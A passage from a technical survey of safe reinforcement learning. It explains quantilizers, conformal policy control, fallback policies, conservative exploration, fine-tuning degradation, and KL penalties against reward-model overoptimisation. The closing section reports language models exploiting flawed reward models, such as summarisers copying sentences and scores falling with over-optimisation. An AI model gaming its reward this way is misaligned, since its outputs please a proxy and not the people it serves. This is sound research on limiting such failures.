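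In the mild-morning example, the baseline shuts off the boiler 1 per cent of the time, and the critic wrongly ranks that action highest. At q = 0.1, the top tenth contains every shut-off and some of the times the baseline turns the heating down, so the quantilizer shuts off the boiler 10 per cent of the time and turns the heating down 90 per cent. Its true reward is 0.80, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. Raising the critic's estimate for the shut-off from 3 to 20 made the policy worse than the baseline under every KL penalty, but it doesn't change the quantilizer's policy, which depends only on the ranking. But at q = 0.01, the quantilizer always shuts off the boiler and earns −1.

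The cap restricts good actions as much as bad ones. If the baseline picks an excellent heating schedule on one day in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 will pick it on at most one day in 100,000.

Taylor's bound also depends on what the reward leaves out. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) states the assumption that the missing part can only be a cost, and that this cost is small under the baseline. Carey argues that people may forget to penalise some failures, but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. Under this assumption, quantilization gives the best guaranteed lower bound on true performance. If the reward also leaves out benefits, the guarantee fails. For example, if leaving the heating unchanged prevents mould but the reward doesn't count this, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 loses the whole benefit because it never leaves the heating unchanged.

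The simplest quantilizer for a sequence of decisions ranks complete plans, but the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids this by assuming the unknown harm is a penalty in the reward at each step, and gives an algorithm that finds the policy in polynomial time. The frozen pipe would fit this assumption only if the state recorded how long the boiler had been off.

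### Conformal Policy Control: choosing the cap from data

A hospital is more likely to know what risk it can accept than what cap to set. Dividing the acceptable risk by the baseline's risk gives a safe cap, but the cap is often stricter than necessary because the calculation assumes that the new policy makes every harmful action as likely as the cap allows.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use records of actual violations to set the cap. The method works as follows:

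1. Run a safe policy and record each situation, each action, its reward and whether it broke the safety constraint.
2. Train a new policy on some of the records, by any method, and keep the rest for calibration.
3. For a candidate cap C, cut the new policy's probability for each action to at most C times the safe policy's, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Estimate the capped policy's violation rate by weighting each calibration record by its likelihood ratio. Include one imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest plausible weight.
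5. Start from a cap so small that the result is the safe policy itself. Raise it until the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance α, and keep the last cap that passed.

The imaginary record and the order of the search both guard against a selection effect. A designer who estimated the risk of many policies and took the boldest one that looked safe would tend to pick a policy whose risk had been underestimated by chance.

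Suppose the new heating policy shuts off the boiler 59 per cent of the time, as the policy with the weakest KL penalty did in the earlier table. Every shut-off counts as a violation, and the hospital tolerates a violation rate of 5 per cent. With 1,000 calibration mornings, ten of them with shut-offs, the method chooses C = 1.98. The capped policy shuts off the boiler 4.6 per cent of the time and earns a true reward of 0.67, compared with −0.275 for the uncapped policy. With 100 mornings and one shut-off, the imaginary record has more influence, and the method allows shut-offs only 2.6 per cent of the time. With fewer than 19 records, even the safe policy would fail the test.

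Shut-offs become 4.6 times as likely under a cap of 1.98 because the method rescales the probabilities after applying the cap. Cutting the probability of shut-offs leaves a total of only 0.43, so the method more than doubles every probability to bring the total back to 1. The estimated risk accounts for this, but anyone applying the simple ratio argument has to use the ratio after rescaling.

The controller can enforce the cap by drawing an action from the new policy, rejecting it with a probability that depends on how far its ratio exceeds the cap, and drawing again after a rejection. In the example, it rejects about 97 per cent of proposed shut-offs and no other actions, so each decision takes 2.3 draws on average. For a language model, each rejected draw can be a complete answer. The user can change the tolerance without retraining.

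### What Conformal Policy Control guarantees

The expected loss at each round is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap depends on any single record. If α is 0.05, B is 1 and replacing one record changes the cap by 2 per cent on average, the bound is 0.069.

The theorem assumes that the safe policy's risk is at most α and that each policy gives nonzero probability to every action the others might take. It also assumes that the designer can calculate these probabilities and that new situations come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The last assumption is a problem for an hourly heating controller, because each action changes later temperatures. The hospital could treat a whole day's schedule as one action, which again means capping the ratio for the whole day.

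The theorem uses exact weights, which take too much computation to calculate. Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all past policies as one mixture, and they estimate the largest weight from a sample. The experiments therefore test an approximation of the method that the theorem covers.

In the hardest test, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols for an artificial problem that resembles protein design. Further training improved the model over 20 rounds, but without a cap, more than 80 per cent of its sequences were soon invalid. The cap controlled this rate. With tolerances above 0.6, the capped model did slightly better than the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer trials on invalid sequences. A hospital could not accept a failure rate close to 0.6, so this result is weak evidence that strict safety limits leave performance intact.

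A second experiment let a learner choose which records to label in three datasets, with a tolerance of 0.2 for choosing unsuitable ones. The method stayed within the tolerance while prediction error fell, in some cases below that of an unrestricted learner. In a two-dimensional search problem with a tolerance of 0.4, the method stayed well below the limit at three settings of the search algorithm. Without a cap, the same algorithm exceeded 0.4 and earned no more reward.

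The guarantee is an average over situations, so one ward could have many violations while the others have few. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, show how a treatment can raise average welfare while harming many people, as when it helps 60 per cent and harms 40 per cent by the same amount. Their method uses statistical tests instead of a ratio cap and limits the probability that its decision leaves a person worse off than no treatment would. It handles a single yes-or-no treatment with a yes-or-no outcome.

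### Handing control back when predicted cost is too high

A ratio cap limits behaviour that is unusual for the baseline, even when that behaviour is harmless. A learner that can predict harm can instead act freely until a proposed action looks too risky, then let the baseline take over.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this with an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy, trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and a limit d on the expected discounted cost of an episode. Before each action, it adds two numbers:

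cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action and following the cautious policy afterwards

If the total is below d, the learner acts. Otherwise the cautious policy does.

Suppose the hospital allows a total cost of 2, and the learner has already used 0.8. Shutting off the boiler now and then handing over to the cautious policy has a pessimistic discounted cost of 1.5. That would bring the total to 2.3, which is over the limit, so the cautious policy chooses the action instead. Turning the heating down has a pessimistic cost of 0.9, which would bring the total to only 1.7, so the learner may do that. Each calculation includes a safe way to finish the episode, so the learner can't use up the allowance and then have no action left within the limit.

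SOOPER computes the pessimistic cost using a learned model of the environment. In practice, it trains several neural networks to predict what happens next and raises the cost wherever their predictions differ. As data accumulates, the predictions match more often and the learner can act in more situations.

SOOPER trains the new policy inside this model. Whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, the simulated episode ends with a reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. This rewards the learner for finding better behaviour that does not trigger the fallback. When Wendl and colleagues removed this ending, the learner kept incurring high costs on the two tasks they tested. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the learner to collect the data it lacks.

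The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in *every* episode of learning. It also bounds the *cumulative regret*, the total reward lost relative to the best safe policy. If the environment is regular enough to learn efficiently, this regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

These guarantees require a lot of prior knowledge. The cautious policy has to satisfy the limit in every environment that seems plausible at the start. The designer also has to know how sharply the environment, rewards and costs can change between similar states. The model's uncertainty ranges have to contain the true values, but a set of neural networks can agree and still all be wrong. The theory also assumes that each episode ends with a reset, and a hospital building is never reset.

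Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks where the environment differed from the one used for the cautious policy. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limits on all five, and its reward matched or beat that of any other method that did so on a given task. They then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward. It also improved safely when it started from a policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

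Pessimism slows learning because a larger penalty for uncertainty triggers the fallback more often. In one simulated task, a larger penalty satisfied the safety constraint more consistently, while a smaller one gave higher reward. The extra computation was minor. A good cautious policy can also speed up learning. When the target in a navigation task was made half as wide, SOOPER learned to reach it by starting from a policy trained on the wider target. Learners that started from scratch failed to reach it within 200 episodes, and a learner that used simple braking as its fallback was safe but slower.

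Jump-start methods also switch policies within an episode, but the existing policy acts first to bring the learner to useful states.

### Spending a performance budget

The fallback in SOOPER depends on a predicted cost. *Conservative exploration* applies a similar rule to performance: the learner may experiment only if its total reward will stay close to what the baseline would have received. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes the rule for the simplest case, where actions have no lasting effects. A learning algorithm proposes an action, and the learner takes it if the total reward will still be close enough to the baseline's afterwards. Otherwise it takes the baseline's action.

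Suppose the baseline earns 10 a day and the hospital requires the learner to earn at least 90 per cent of the baseline's total. Each baseline day then adds 1 to the budget. An experiment that might earn nothing could use up 9, so it has to wait for nine baseline days. If the data show that it will earn at least 6, three days are enough. If the requirement is 99 per cent, an experiment that might earn nothing has to wait for 99 days. Once the learner finds a policy that earns 12, each day of using it adds 3 to the budget under the 90 per cent requirement, so the learner can experiment more often.

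*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extended this to actions with lasting effects. After a day without heating, the building is cold, so returning to the baseline may earn less than usual for some time. The learner therefore has to compare its performance with how the baseline would have done if it had been in control from the beginning. The comparison uses expected rewards, because even the best possible policy can fall behind through bad luck.

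The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps ranges of plausible rewards and transition probabilities. It finds the policy that would do best if the environment were as favourable as the data allow, then calculates how badly that policy might do. It runs the policy only if the worst case fits within the budget. Otherwise it runs the baseline, which still provides data that narrows the ranges.

With high probability, total expected reward stays at or above the required fraction of the baseline's throughout learning. This guarantee assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, so it does not cover permanent damage, such as a boiler explosion, however large the budget.

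A cumulative budget also permits a very bad episode after many good ones. The hospital could build up its budget all autumn and use all of it on one freezing day. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) instead requires the expected return in every episode to be at most κ below the baseline's. Its algorithm, StepMix, mixes the action probabilities of the baseline with those of an optimistic policy, and gives the optimistic policy more weight as that policy's worst plausible return rises. StepMix needs either a known safe baseline or a large enough dataset from one.

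The theory gives a price for this extra protection. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and K episodes, an unrestricted learner's regret grows in proportion to √(H³SAK), apart from logarithmic factors. If the baseline earns Δ less than the best policy, the two kinds of constraint add these terms:

| Constraint | Extra regret |
|---|---|
| Cumulative budget | H³SA × Δ / [κ(κ + Δ)] |
| Limit in every episode | H³SA × Δ / κ² |

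Neither term grows with K, so the relative loss from caution disappears in the long run. Protecting every episode makes the extra term 1 + Δ/κ times as large, which is a factor of 11 if the baseline is 10 below the best policy and the hospital tolerates a loss of 1. Halving the tolerated loss then quadruples the extra term. With 24 hourly decisions, 25 states and 4 actions, H³SA is already about 1.4 million, so a hospital that runs one episode a day might never run enough of them for the relative loss to become small.

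Counting states is impossible when temperatures vary continuously. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) instead checks the condition by reweighting the learner's own past data with likelihood ratios. The paper proves that, with high probability, one version for continuous problems never breaks the condition, and it adapts the idea to neural networks. The reweighting has high variance, as it does in high-confidence policy improvement.

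## Early degradation against final performance in online fine-tuning

Conservative exploration lets a learner experiment only when its reward budget allows. Most research on online fine-tuning sets no such budget. A policy trained offline keeps learning from live interaction, and researchers measure how far its performance falls before it rises.

Performance can fall sharply early in fine-tuning even when the policy starts out nearly perfect. Wang and colleagues trained policies on expert data for three simulated robots, then fine-tuned them with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm that explores by keeping its actions partly random. The policies for the hopping and walking robots fell to nearly the level of a random policy before recovering. For the running robot, better starting policies lost more performance.

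### How a critic's errors undo a good policy

In the toy case described earlier, a learner copies an unseen state's inflated value back to the action that led there. Suppose normal overnight heating is worth 50 and letting the building go cold is worth 20. The logs contain no cold nights. The critic correctly estimates normal heating at 50, but it estimates letting the building go cold at 40 and the cold state itself at 80.

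Ignoring discounting, each cold night moves the estimate for cooling a tenth of the way towards the cold state's estimated value, and moves that value a tenth of the way towards the 20 that the learner receives. After four exploratory cold nights, the estimate for cooling has risen above 50. The learner then chooses seven more cold nights before the estimate falls below 50 again.

Wang and colleagues found signs of a related problem in SAC. After 10,000 updates, they used the critic from before fine-tuning to score SAC's preferred actions in 1,000 recorded states. SAC had shifted towards actions that the old critic rated above the offline policy's choices. The offline algorithm had avoided those actions because the data did not support them.

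A critic that underestimates values can also harm the policy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is an offline method that lowers the estimated values of unrecorded actions. Suppose normal heating leads to a state worth 50, but the critic estimates its value at 10 because it differs slightly from the recorded states. With a reward of 1, the target for normal heating is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so many worse actions now have higher estimated values.

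In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that when online training on a simulated kitchen task began without the offline data, success under CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL, a variant of CQL that limits its pessimism, recovered but struggled to improve on its starting level. Zhou and colleagues use "unlearning" for a drop with possible recovery and "forgetting" for damage that makes recovery nearly impossible.

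### Protection slows later learning

Wang and colleagues compared methods on the three robots with expert data, mediocre data and a mixture of the two. They ran each of the nine combinations 15 times with default settings. SAC's performance dropped the most early on, but it also achieved some of the largest final improvements.

InAC, an offline algorithm that gives no probability to actions the behaviour policy would never take, was the most stable alternative. It avoided most of the drop but learned slowly. IQL and AWAC also avoided most of the drop, though IQL did so less reliably. When the starting policy was mediocre, SAC overtook all three by a wide margin on some tasks.

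Two methods designed for fine-tuning did not prevent severe drops from near-optimal starts:

- PROTO adds a KL penalty for distance from a slowly updated copy of the learner, a moving reference that does not hold the policy near its starting point.
- PEX (policy expansion) keeps the offline policy frozen and trains a second policy beside it. It chooses between their proposed actions at random, favouring the one with the higher estimated value. If the critic puts a bad new action at 80 and a good old one at 50, PEX will usually take the bad one.

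Wang and colleagues tested both methods on two of the robots, along with a version of SAC that started from ten conservatively trained critics. Each method degraded on at least one robot.

More pessimism did not solve the problem either. When the learner used the lowest of ten critics' estimates, performance on the running and walking robots quickly dropped and did not return to its starting level in 700,000 steps. With two critics, performance also dropped sharply, but learning was faster and the final policy was better. More critics did help on the hopping robot. The median estimate sped up learning but did not reduce the early drop.

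### Handing over the episode from the end

*Jump-start reinforcement learning* (Uchendu and colleagues, 2023) limits when the learner acts. A guide policy, usually the offline one, controls the first h steps of each episode, and the learner controls the rest. At first the learner controls only the last step or so. As its performance improves, h shrinks and the learner takes over earlier.

A mistake near the end of an episode leaves little time for further harm. If rewards are never negative and arrive evenly over 1,000 steps, a learner that controls only the last 50 steps can lose at most 5 per cent of the return. This limit depends on the episode ending with a reset, which does not happen in a hospital building.

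The original method reduces h when the average return over the last few episodes is no more than a set tolerance below the best so far. A large tolerance hands over control quickly but risks a drop in return, while a small one can leave a poor guide in control for too long. Wang and colleagues found that small tolerances worked better for policies trained on expert data and larger ones for policies trained on mediocre data.

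Their automatic version, AJS, removes this choice. It uses InAC for the guide and SAC for the learner, and both continue to train. A separate network, trained first on the offline data and then on new experience, estimates the return of the current combination of guide and learner. After each episode, AJS gives the learner more steps and the guide fewer if this estimate is at least as high as the estimate from before fine-tuning. With 500 episodes of 1,000 steps, each increase is 4 steps, so the learner would control whole episodes after 250 increases.

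AJS degraded only slightly more than InAC early in fine-tuning and improved more by the end. Its final improvement was similar to SAC's, but it degraded much less. Ordinary jump-start methods with a tolerance of zero degraded slightly less than AJS but improved much less.

On the running robot with expert data, the guide kept control for more than 900 of the 1,000 steps because there was little to gain. With mediocre data, AJS handed over control much faster. Wang and colleagues also tried fixed handover schedules of three shapes at several speeds, and all led to severe degradation.

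AJS still relies on a learned value estimate, which can be wrong for the same reasons as any critic. But the guide chooses most of the early actions, so at first the estimate mostly concerns familiar behaviour.

### Repairing the critic before fine-tuning

If the critic's errors cause the drop, a learner can correct them before it changes the policy. Warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL), by Zhou and colleagues, first runs the frozen offline policy for 5,000 steps. It then discards the offline data and fine-tunes with SAC, using ten critics and four updates per step. The early updates therefore include real outcomes of the policy's own actions. In their experiments, WSRL learned faster and reached higher performance than methods that kept the offline data.

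WSRL does not penalize distance from the offline policy. The warm-up does not reduce performance because the policy does not change, but it can take a long time. For a controller that makes one decision an hour, 5,000 steps take about seven months.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, train no critic offline. They keep the pretrained policy and give a new critic a short warm-up before fine-tuning.

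Even an accurate critic may not prevent degradation during fine-tuning. In *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained new critics to evaluate an offline policy without deliberate pessimism. When they used these critics for fine-tuning, performance fell sharply and did not recover. The critics still overrated some actions that the policy rarely took, so the first updates pushed the policy towards those actions.

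Their remedy is to make the critic agree with the policy. SAC's best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets how random the policy is. This means that an action's probability implies a value. If a* is the policy's most likely action, the critic's estimate for any other action a may be at most

Q(s,a*) − α ln[π(a*|s)/π(a|s)]

Suppose the policy leaves the heating unchanged 70 per cent of the time, an action with an estimated value of 50, and shuts off the boiler 1 per cent of the time. At α = 1, the shut-off's value is capped at 50 − ln 70 = 45.8. The cap would lower an estimate of 80 to 45.8 and leave an estimate of 30 as it is. The first updates then do not push the policy towards shut-offs. If shutting off the boiler really is better, the learner has to discover that from new data.

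During fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues also limit the learner's distance from the best policy it has found so far. For SAC, they measure this distance with KL divergence and enforce the limit with an automatically adjusted multiplier. The reference policy changes only after a measured improvement, whereas PROTO's follows the learner even when performance is falling. But the method measures performance every 1,000 steps and keeps the best result, so a lucky score can count as an improvement.

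In most of the locomotion tests, their method improved faster and more steadily than the other methods. An earlier method with several pessimistic critics sometimes reached higher final performance, but its performance often dropped sharply at the start. The table shows success rates on two small mazes before and after 200,000 online steps.

| Method | Simple maze | Maze with varied starts and goals |
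|---|---|---|
| IQL | 80.8 → 80.8 | 56.6 → 35.8 |
| PEX | 85.0 → 96.2 | 12.6 → 16.0 |
| Cal-QL | 80.8 → 97.0 | 23.8 → 71.2 |
| Luo and colleagues, with SAC | 92.8 → 93.6 | 43.8 → 79.8 |
| Luo and colleagues, with PPO | 77.3 → 98.0 | 56.4 → 86.3 |

### Adjusting the strength of the constraint

A learner can also keep its cloning penalty and change the weight as it learns. Adaptive behaviour cloning (Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sets the weight using the return over a short window and in the current episode, so the penalty can weaken while performance is good and strengthen after it drops. Like an adaptive KL coefficient, this rule reacts only after the damage has begun, and a single unlucky episode can trigger it.

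Using one weight for every state can also constrain the learner too much in some states and too little in others. The hospital's learner may be proficient on mild mornings but not yet in frost. Li, Xiao and colleagues criticise methods that overlook such differences, and adapt fine-tuning to the policy's proficiency in each state (*State Proficiency-Based Adaptive Fine-Tuning for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*).

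### The dataset or the pretrained policy?

RLPD (Ball and colleagues, 2023) draws half of each training batch from the offline data but starts from a randomly initialised policy, so it loses all the pretrained policy's early performance. It still outperforms WSRL by a wide margin on a task where a robotic hand moves a ball, though WSRL does much better in a large maze.

Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, explain the difference by comparing two starting points, the pretrained policy's return and the average return in the dataset. They call the higher of the two the offline prior, and write

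best performance = offline prior + degradation + later improvement

Degradation is the lowest return during fine-tuning minus the prior, so it is zero or negative. Later improvement is the highest return minus the lowest. The highest return therefore equals the prior plus degradation plus later improvement. For one hopping-robot dataset, the recorded runs averaged 0.15 and the policy that Cal-QL learned from them scored 1.00, which is the prior here. If that policy fell to 0.40 and later reached 1.10, the sum would be 1.10 = 1.00 − 0.60 + 0.70.

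The identity holds for any learning curve because the lowest return cancels out, so it yields no prediction by itself. The prediction comes from the further claim that a learner should preserve whichever source performs better. In the robotic-hand task, all 36 recorded attempts succeeded, but the policy that Cal-QL learned from them succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, so there was almost nothing of value in that policy to preserve.

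Li and colleagues tested this claim in 63 settings, combining 21 datasets with three kinds of pretraining. In each setting, they ran six fine-tuning methods ten times. Two methods preserved the pretrained policy, one by using a 5,000-step warm-up and the other by continuing the offline algorithm's regularisation. Two others preserved the dataset by replaying it, and one of these also reset the networks. The table compares the better method from each pair.

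| Before fine-tuning | Preserving the policy won | No clear difference | Preserving the dataset won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better (32 settings) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal (8) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dataset better (23) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

The prediction was right in 45 settings and the opposite of the result in 3. Always predicting a win for the policy-preserving methods would have been right in 27. The theory is weakest in the middle row, where it predicts a tie. Widening the margin for "about equal" from 0.05 to 0.1 puts more settings in that row and cuts the number of correct predictions to 37.

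The critic's errors may explain this. Without the recorded data, its error on that data grew sharply in both representative cases Li and colleagues examined. Where the dataset was better than the policy, the error was about ten times as large and the value estimates diverged.

The next table gives average results after 500,000 steps on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance. The net gain is the best performance minus the offline prior.

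| Fine-tuning method | Degradation, policy better | Net gain, policy better | Net gain, dataset better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | −0.40 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| Warm-up | −0.39 | 0.47 | −0.18 |
| Offline regularisation | −0.20 | 0.32 | −0.39 |
| Dataset replay | −0.38 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Dataset replay and reset | −0.62 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Regularisation and replay | −0.12 | 0.27 | −0.17 |

Warm-up gave the largest net gain when the policy was better, but it barely reduced the average drop. Combining regularisation with replay cut the drop by more than two thirds but also reduced the gain by more than a third. Results varied so much between settings that the small differences between the top methods mean little.

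Caution reduced the net gain less over a short run. After 50,000 steps in the settings where the policy was better, combining regularisation with replay had a degradation of −0.07 and a net gain of 0.13. Without protection, the figures were −0.35 and 0.17. A hospital that can run only a short trial would therefore lose little net gain by choosing the most cautious method.

The hospital can calculate the average return from its logs, but it has to run the pretrained policy to measure that policy's return. When Li and colleagues classified the settings using the critic's estimates instead of measured returns, only 51 per cent of predictions were right and 30 per cent were the opposite of the actual result. The hospital would need a short live trial or a good simulator to know which of the two, the logged data or the pretrained policy, to preserve.

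Li, Ni and colleagues apply the same reasoning in *RL Fine-Tuning Is a Stability–Plasticity Problem* to robots and language models trained first on demonstrations. A model that already performs as well as its demonstrations doesn't need them during reinforcement learning. On long or difficult tasks, the demonstrations may be much better than the model, and replaying them can help.

### Results on real robots

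*What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on physical machines, with more than 100 training runs on a robotic arm, a four-legged robot and a small race car. Each policy was first trained in a simulator and performed worse on the real machine, because friction and contact differed from the simulation.

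In simulation, they confirmed the pattern that Wang and colleagues describe. When the race car's dynamics changed, ordinary SAC developed widespread overestimates of value as its performance collapsed. To let the critic catch up before the policy changed, they updated the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps. If each critic update removes a tenth of the critic's error, one update leaves 90 per cent of it to distort the next policy update, while 20 leave 12 per cent.

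SAC with this change improved the policy on all three robots. The version that gave the policy and critic equal numbers of updates often failed to improve the policy, even after a warm-up. The warm-up helped the four-legged robot and the car but was unnecessary for the arm. Reusing real data from earlier trials made learning faster and more reliable. After about ten minutes of training, including resets, the arm could grasp and lift a cube almost every time.

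These runs show that simple changes can stabilise fine-tuning, but they don't show that fine-tuning is safe. People reset the robots and watched for danger, and a failed grasp does little harm. Nothing limited how far the policy could move from its starting point, and each experiment had only three runs per setting.

Other 2026 work on robots also aims to protect the starting policy. *FORCE* (2026) uses a warm-up to prevent an early collapse in large models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, and was tested on a real arm. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) fine-tunes a cloned policy with a learned reward that is consistent with what the policy already does, so the first updates are less likely to undo it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that regularisation limits drift but cannot guarantee that a robot keeps its earlier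 skills, so developers have to test those skills directly.

Early drops in performance also remain in methods that perform well overall. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method, HiP3, took a median of 12,000 steps to return to its starting performance over 24 simulated runs, and 38,000 in the slowest run. At one decision an hour, that is 16 months and more than four years. On one running-robot dataset, the drop was about seven times as large when the online task differed from the original. The paper recommends keeping the offline policy as a fallback.

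### Is some early loss unavoidable?

Wang and colleagues tested whether moving directly from the offline policy to a better one would avoid the early drop in performance. They blended the offline policy with SAC's final policy in varying proportions and measured how well each blend performed. On the running robot with expert data, a 70/30 blend performed almost as badly as a random policy, although both original policies were good. Performance approached the optimum only when SAC's policy made up more than about 80 per cent of the blend.

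This rules out only the straight route between those two policies. Delgrange and colleagues' theorem, described earlier, shows that small enough updates can reach the best policy without any loss of performance if the learner knows the exact advantage of every action. The obstacle is therefore the learner's incomplete knowledge of those advantages.

Suppose an untested heating schedule earns, on average, either 2 more or 2 less per day than the current one, and the logs fit both possibilities equally well. A learner has to try the schedule to benefit from it, and will lose an average of 2 per day of trials if it is worse. If daily results have a standard deviation of 10, identifying the better schedule with 98 per cent confidence takes about 100 days of trials, for a total loss of about 200 if the new schedule is worse. Any learner that can gain from a better schedule therefore has to accept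 some risk of loss from a worse one.

Sparse rewards can make early degradation much worse. Zhou and colleagues point out that a minor change in an action can then cause a huge change in return. For example, a robot that misses a handle by a centimetre gets no reward. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some unlearning may be unavoidable.

But none of this requires a good policy to fall to the level of a random one. The hospital could spread its 100 trial days over several winters, or try the schedule in a single ward. SAC's collapse in the locomotion tests comes mostly from acting on untested estimates, and a learner using AJS can avoid much of that collapse while reaching about the same final performance.

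### Tuning the constraint on the live system

Almost every method here has a setting that trades early degradation against final performance, such as a penalty weight, a tolerance or a warm-up length. Researchers usually choose it, like the cloning weight, by trying several values in the test environment. Wang and colleagues compare this to testing settings on a hospital's heating while patients and doctors are in the building. Each trial with too weak a constraint causes the early degradation that the constraint was meant to prevent.

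It would also take far too long, since Wang and colleagues judged each jump-start tolerance over 500,000 steps, or 57 years of hourly decisions. Li and colleagues' comparison has a similar limitation, because they chose the better method in each pair after seeing the results. Knowing which source to preserve narrows the choice but does not determine how strongly to preserve it.

No single method is best in every environment, so *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a limited number of online steps among candidate policies to find the one that will perform best after fine-tuning. This makes better use of the steps, but they are still taken on a live system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy must meet the safety requirements of an online control system from the moment it starts to collect new data.

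Settings that work without adjustment are therefore more valuable than slightly better ones that need tuning. As and colleagues used the same ratio of 20 critic updates to one policy update on three very different robots. AJS used a tolerance of zero for all nine combinations of robot and data. However, Wang and colleagues had chosen a setting of the offline algorithm by comparing how well the resulting policies performed. A hospital could make that comparison only in a simulator or on its own wards.

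## Does a KL penalty stop language models from exploiting a flawed reward?

When a language model exploits a flaw in its reward, training does not correct it, because the flawed reward is the model's only feedback. By contrast, a robot that overrates an untested action will eventually try it, and the result will correct its estimate. Developers have long tried to limit this exploitation in language models by penalising distance from the starting model, but experimental results differ on how much this helps.

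### How the penalty enters training

For a language model, each token is an action. The reward often comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which ones people prefer. The reward model scores only complete answers. The reference policy μ is a frozen copy of the language model from just before reinforcement learning, usually after training to imitate example answers.

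Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on the reward

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β ln[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

Σₜ [ln π(yₜ | x and earlier tokens) − ln μ(yₜ | x and earlier tokens)]

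To compute the penalty, the training program runs both models on the same answer and subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities from the new model's. If the new model gives a token a probability of 10 per cent and the reference gives it 1 per cent, that token adds 2.3 nats. At β = 0.05, this lowers the reward by 0.12. A token that has become less likely raises the reward slightly, but the log-probability difference averaged over the new model's own answers is KL(π‖μ), which is never negative.

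Some papers report this divergence per token and others per answer. A divergence of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 50-token summary and 100 nats over a 1,000-token essay.

Most training also uses PPO's clipping, which limits how much each update changes the model but does not keep the model near its starting point. Setting the KL coefficient β to zero removes the penalty but leaves the clipping in place.

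### The first warnings

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep answers varied and similar to those on which the reward model is reliable. In their style tasks, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked people to judge only the style. Runs with the same β sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences from the reference, so in some experiments they adjusted β by up to 2 per cent per update to reach a chosen KL.

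A KL penalty cannot correct flaws in the human judgements used to train a reward model. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise articles, the models mostly copied whole sentences. Human labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies against one reward model with a range of KL penalty coefficients, then asked people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even though their predicted quality stayed high. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less. One heavily optimised model had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference, which is more than 5 nats per token at the target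 length of under 48 tokens.

A strong enough penalty avoided this decline, but stopping the training sooner might have done the same.

### Gao's experiment: a penalty that works like stopping early

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the smaller models and tracked its gold score.

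Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

gold score = d (a − b ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The score returns to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times as far. KL is the square of d, so the whole gain is gone once the KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A run that peaked at 20 nats would be back where it started at about 148. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out.

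Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. They then repeated one with several penalty coefficients and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. A penalised run followed the same curve as an unpenalised one and settled at an earlier point on it. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance but not the gold score, so the gap between the two widened.

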